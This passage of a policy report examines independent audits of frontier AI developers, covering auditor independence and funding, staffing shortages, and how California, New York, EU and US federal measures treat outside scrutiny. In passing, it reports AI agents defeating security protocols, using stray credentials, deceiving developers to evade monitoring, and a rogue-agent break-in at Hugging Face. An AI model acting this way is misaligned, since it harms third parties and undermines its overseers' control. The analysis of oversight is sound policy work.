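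Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one employee to coordinate the audit and running an internal review first, both of which would save time. But an auditor who must go through one employee depends heavily on that person, and an internal review gives staff time to tidy up. If they fix real problems, the company becomes safer, but the auditor will get too favourable an impression of how it normally works. The FBI's practice of announcing which wiretap applications it would review had the same drawback.

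Another objection is that disclosure could discourage companies from looking for problems. METR accepts that this could happen, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. Homewood and colleagues give a legal reason. If a review shows that a company knew about a danger and didn't respond, the review could help prove negligence in court. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company not to commission one.

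METR suggests sharing the most sensitive findings with a government body, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary instead of the public. WANO, the international association of nuclear power operators, goes further by reviewing plants in confidence and allowing them to announce only that a review took place. Confidentiality probably makes staff more candid, but it gives the public very little assurance.

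A company could also log incidents under a fixed definition, and the auditor could sample transcripts to estimate how many it missed. A company that reported no incidents because it hadn't looked would then do badly in the audit. But the auditor would have to read the sampled transcripts, which brings back the objection about trade secrets.

### Who pays the auditor?

AI evaluators currently get their money from donations and from fees paid by the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a company's business may start approving whatever it does. They list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, large customers and an industry levy as other possible sources of money. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but they don't recommend a funding model because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. Insurers want accurate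 estimates of risk, but they care mainly about losses they would have to pay for, which may not include a catastrophe that bankrupts both the developer and the insurer.

A common benchmark in other fields is that an auditor's independence is threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to stay below 15%, or ten to keep each at 10%. There may be too few frontier developers to meet that limit, in which case the auditor would also need clients outside the field.

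METR avoids the problem by refusing money from the companies it evaluates and, according to El Destape, from their employees. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has still criticised METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Some of METR's donors belong to the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about the dangers of AI. These connections don't make METR's findings wrong, and METR has publicly rejected one of Anthropic's safety arguments. But the connections matter more because Anthropic itself chose METR.

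Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They want standard contracts, so that a company can't shop for the most accommodating auditor. They also want an oversight body like the PCAOB that could inspect auditors and revoke their accreditation. More than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter demanding full independence for evaluators, broad access to models, and protection from retaliation by AI companies, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

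### Too few auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo about 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI requires six people for four months, which would have been 30–40% of its staff at the time of the estimate. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" and struggle even to read and answer all of developers' safety claims.

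Accounting firms could supply more people. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest highly for their experience with compliance reviews and their ability to protect sensitive information, but say these firms know little about frontier AI. They rate organisations like METR and Apollo as strong on AI but with no experience of compliance reviews as of 2025. A joint team makes sense for this work, because accountants know how to test whether a list is complete and AI evaluators are more likely to recognise a violation in a transcript. However, each firm could more easily blame the other for a mistake, so one lead auditor should take responsibility for the conclusion.

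### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and says outside evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish without prior restrictions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos de IA* (2026). Its own lowest tier of evaluators does not meet the last requirement, because they need Anthropic's approval to publish.

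METR's team is also small by comparison. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience to draw on. He regards six people at Anthropic as a pilot and says the real test is whether their number grows as the models become more capable. Rotation would matter even with a larger team, because people who spend years sharing an office with the staff they assess may become reluctant to embarrass them.

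The larger difference is in their powers. A bank can't send its examiners away, and its regulator can order it to change its practices. METR works at Anthropic by invitation. It has the advantage of being able to publish its findings, while bank regulators generally keep their examination reports confidential. But if Anthropic ignored those findings or ended the arrangement, METR could do little except say so publicly. Giving AI auditors the powers of bank examiners would require legislation.

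## What outside scrutiny does the law require?

Neither California nor New York requires a frontier AI developer to hire an outside auditor. The EU's AI Act doesn't either, but it lets regulators demand documents and examine models. A bill in Congress would require audits of the largest developers, and six companies have promised the White House that they will have them anyway.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Internal deployment | Outside auditor | Access and records | Enforcer |
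| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | In force | Covered | Not required | Published safety plans; incident reports; confidential risk summaries | Attorney General |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted, not yet operating | Covered if the audited law covers it | Not required | Auditors keep records for ten years | Government Operations Agency |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Reaches models developed or operated in the state | Not required | Published safety plans; incident reports | Financial regulator, Attorney General |
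| EU AI Act | In force | Disputed | Not required, but regulators can appoint experts | Documents, model access and source code on demand | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Mainly models bound for the EU market | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | "Appropriate" access | Commission, through the AI Act |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Covers online platforms, not AI developers as such | Required every year | All relevant data and premises | European Commission |
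| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Depends on its definitions | Required for the largest developers | Reports on models and incidents | Federal government |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Covers training and deployment | Promised | Not specified | Nobody |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

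The law covers internal deployment. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safety measures before using a model "extensively" inside the company. The law doesn't define "extensively." Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks.

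The public can't read these summaries. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, an amendment removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law also requires a public report on each new model when the company makes it available to others, but not on models the company keeps internal.

The framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but the law doesn't require the company to use any. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft would have required annual outside audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

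SB 53 requires very little record-keeping. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Developers have no general duty to keep their agents' transcripts. A developer could delete them after a week without breaking this law, unless it had promised in its framework to keep them longer.

The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a company misses a report, makes a materially false statement about its compliance, or fails to follow its own framework. Because breaking a promise can be illegal, outsiders' criticism has some force, but companies also have a reason to promise as little as possible. In the running example, each of the 100 thefts might count as a violation if the developer had written its ban on using stray credentials into its framework, but probably none would if the ban were only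 in an internal policy.

Most incidents fall below the threshold for reporting. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as covering only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. The law also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify on that ground, but lawyers could dispute nearly every part of the definition. The 15-day deadline for reporting starts only when the company discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has none to report.

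SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers or violations to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Outside auditors aren't among the listed recipients, so an engineer who told METR about unlogged agents would have to rely on other laws for protection.

### Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

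On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws about auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only those on it may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organization, for auditors that show the state they have expertise in assessing AI risks. SB 53 covers internal use, so an audit of compliance with it could too.

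The laws regulate the audits without requiring any. Under CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the bill's successive versions, nobody has to undergo an audit in order to develop or operate an AI system in the state. (California does require independent audits elsewhere in AI. A law on companion chatbots makes their operators undergo child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.)

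AB 1405 has a good rule on scope limitations. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor's report must describe anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years. But the report goes to the audited company and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it, so the company could advertise a favourable conclusion without disclosing the gaps.

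The independence rules are reasonable but became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. An auditor may not assign anyone to the audit who worked on its subject for the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or damage if an approved body had certified their model. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it. The final rule is better because a full defence would have rewarded companies for finding the most lenient certifier.

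In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to move faster, citing agents that had defeated companies' security protocols. The criteria for verification organizations are now due by 1 May 2027, and key work on the register is due by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

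The order also asked for proposals for tougher laws, which followed in mid-November. The proposed laws would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. Verifiers would need a state licence, get sufficient access to models, and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

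The proposal that would matter most for auditors' independence is to consider letting state officials assign them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes METR's Rif Saurous, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. An auditor assigned by the state wouldn't have to worry about whether a company would invite it back. None of this is law yet, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned on 7 December.

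### New York removed its audit requirement

New York came closer to requiring what this report calls a compliance audit. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine their safety protocols. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), developers would have had to publish a redacted summary, send it to the state, and keep it for the life of the model plus five years.

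Hochul had signed the Act on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed the audit requirement and a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes.

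The Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated in New York, so it can cover models that haven't been released. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version has no whistleblower protections. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce the Act together with the state's Attorney General, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The department already supervises banks, so it may have more experience inspecting companies than most agencies that deal with AI.

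### The EU AI Act and its code

The AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers than either state law gives its enforcers. The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the provider's interfaces or other technical means. These powers took effect in August 2026. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or supplying misleading information.

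These powers allow model evaluations but don't require them on a regular schedule. They would be more useful to a regulator that already suspected a problem than to one that wanted to know how often a company's agents steal credentials. The Commission could ask for transcripts under its power to request information, but the Act doesn't explicitly require companies to keep a complete set.

It is also unclear how far the Act covers internal deployment. Most duties begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, and the Act excludes research and development before that point. A recital, which helps courts interpret the law but isn't binding on its own, exempts some models used only for internal processes. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out several ways to read the Act as covering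 internal use, along with the objections. A company that releases a model in Europe must assess the risks from its development as well as its use, so the Act covers at least some of what happened before release. Whether the Act applies is hardest to determine when the company never releases the model.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They don't need outside evaluators if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception is understandable when there are so few evaluators, but it means companies can go without outside testing because of the shortage.

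The Code calls for "appropriate" access but leaves the meaning of that word open, which is why Charnock and colleagues proposed their three levels. A company could argue that a few weeks of queries to the finished model are enough. Signing the Code is also voluntary, and Meta declined, although it must still comply with the Act by other means.

### What Europe's platform audits show

The closest working precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act. Since 2023, it has required very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers duties such as handling complaints and assessing the risks the service creates. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. No frontier AI developer has a comparable duty for its internal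 agents.

A separate EU regulation from 2023 governs audit methods. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels. They may use a sample, but it must be representative, and their report must explain the sample's size and how they chose it. Even a representative sample can easily miss rare violations.

The auditor's overall opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor couldn't examine something, the report must explain why. Unless the opinion is positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. The platform publishes the report with confidential parts removed and gives the Commission the full version. This is a good way to protect trade secrets because the Commission, which has legal powers, can still read the confidential parts.

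In the first reports, published in late 2024, some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. They had reason to be careful, since their findings might have conflicted with the regulator's, but these were the duties on which readers most needed an independent view. Under an AI audit law with the same gap, a developer might receive a clean report that gives no conclusion on the incident of most public concern.

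Platforms also supply the benchmarks they use to judge their own compliance, and auditors have to decide whether those are good enough. This is hard for a duty as open-ended as reducing risks to public debate, whereas a ban on using other people's credentials would be much easier to audit.

The platforms choose their auditors too. The law limits this conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the audit's result, requiring a change of auditor after ten years, and barring firms that sold the platform certain other services in the previous year. These rules could be applied to AI developers without much difficulty, but finding enough firms that meet them would be harder.

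### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create a federal audit requirement. It was introduced on 23 July 2026 and is still a bill. Its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It takes some of its content from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

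The bill's duties would increase with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. The government would license competing private verifiers and could revoke the licences of those that did poor work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this model, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, rather than only when a catastrophe is imminent.

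The measure would require an auditor to decide whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. That would close a gap in SB 53, which lets a company comply by following a weak framework. But an auditor could approve excellent protocols without checking whether anyone follows them, so a good law would also require a compliance audit.

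The sponsors say the bill would regulate both development and deployment. Whether that covers everyday internal use depends on the bill's definitions. SB 53, for example, defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone outside the company. The sponsors also want uniform national standards in place of differing state rules, so the bill could replace stricter requirements if California adopts its November proposals.

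OpenAI supports the audit requirement but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to four layers of control, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

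1. Controls that monitor models during training and deployment and keep them from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The first layer covers much of what happens before release, and the reference to hacking closely matches the year's incidents. The outside auditor has the narrower task of assessing whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). As with Facebook's assessments, a bad control could pass if it operates as intended.

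The accord isn't law because Congress didn't pass it and no agency can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether to turn the steps into legislation later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord has no penalties and doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*). A company could sign a six-week contract for one narrow test and argue that it had complied.

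AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece, argues that every signatory already has all four layers, and that turning them into law would mostly burden smaller competitors. The first claim seems too generous. The companies have commissioned outside evaluations, but few of these have covered a company's controls as a whole. The accord may also have some indirect legal effect, because regulators can act against a company that deceives the public, and a broken public promise could help them prove deception.

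### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

Regulators can already compel companies to hand over evidence without a law on AI audits. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 under its power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In late October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported.

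AI Central reports that the FTC also planned to make demands of METR. Those demands could give the FTC evidence the companies had removed from METR's public reports. But a developer may show an auditor less if it expects a regulator to obtain the auditor's notes. Any future audit law should specify when the government can obtain an auditor's papers, so that companies know in advance.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and both legal grounds are much older than SB 53. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state wants $2,500 per violation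 and an order requiring monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices at issue.

According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company said it has also published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has tested the allegations.

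A subpoena may also produce little at first. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the Attorney General's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered the office's detailed questions about those incidents. If these accounts are accurate, the state had obtained far less by mid-November than the three invited investigators saw in August, when OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts.

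Anything OpenAI gives the Attorney General can become evidence against it, so its lawyers have strong reason to contest each request. The investigators had agreed to limits on their work and couldn't have forced OpenAI to hand over anything, whereas the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce records from any relevant period. A company that destroys evidence during a lawsuit also risks penalties from the court. This gives OpenAI a strong incentive to preserve any transcripts that still exist, but it can't recover those OpenAI deleted before it had a duty to keep them.
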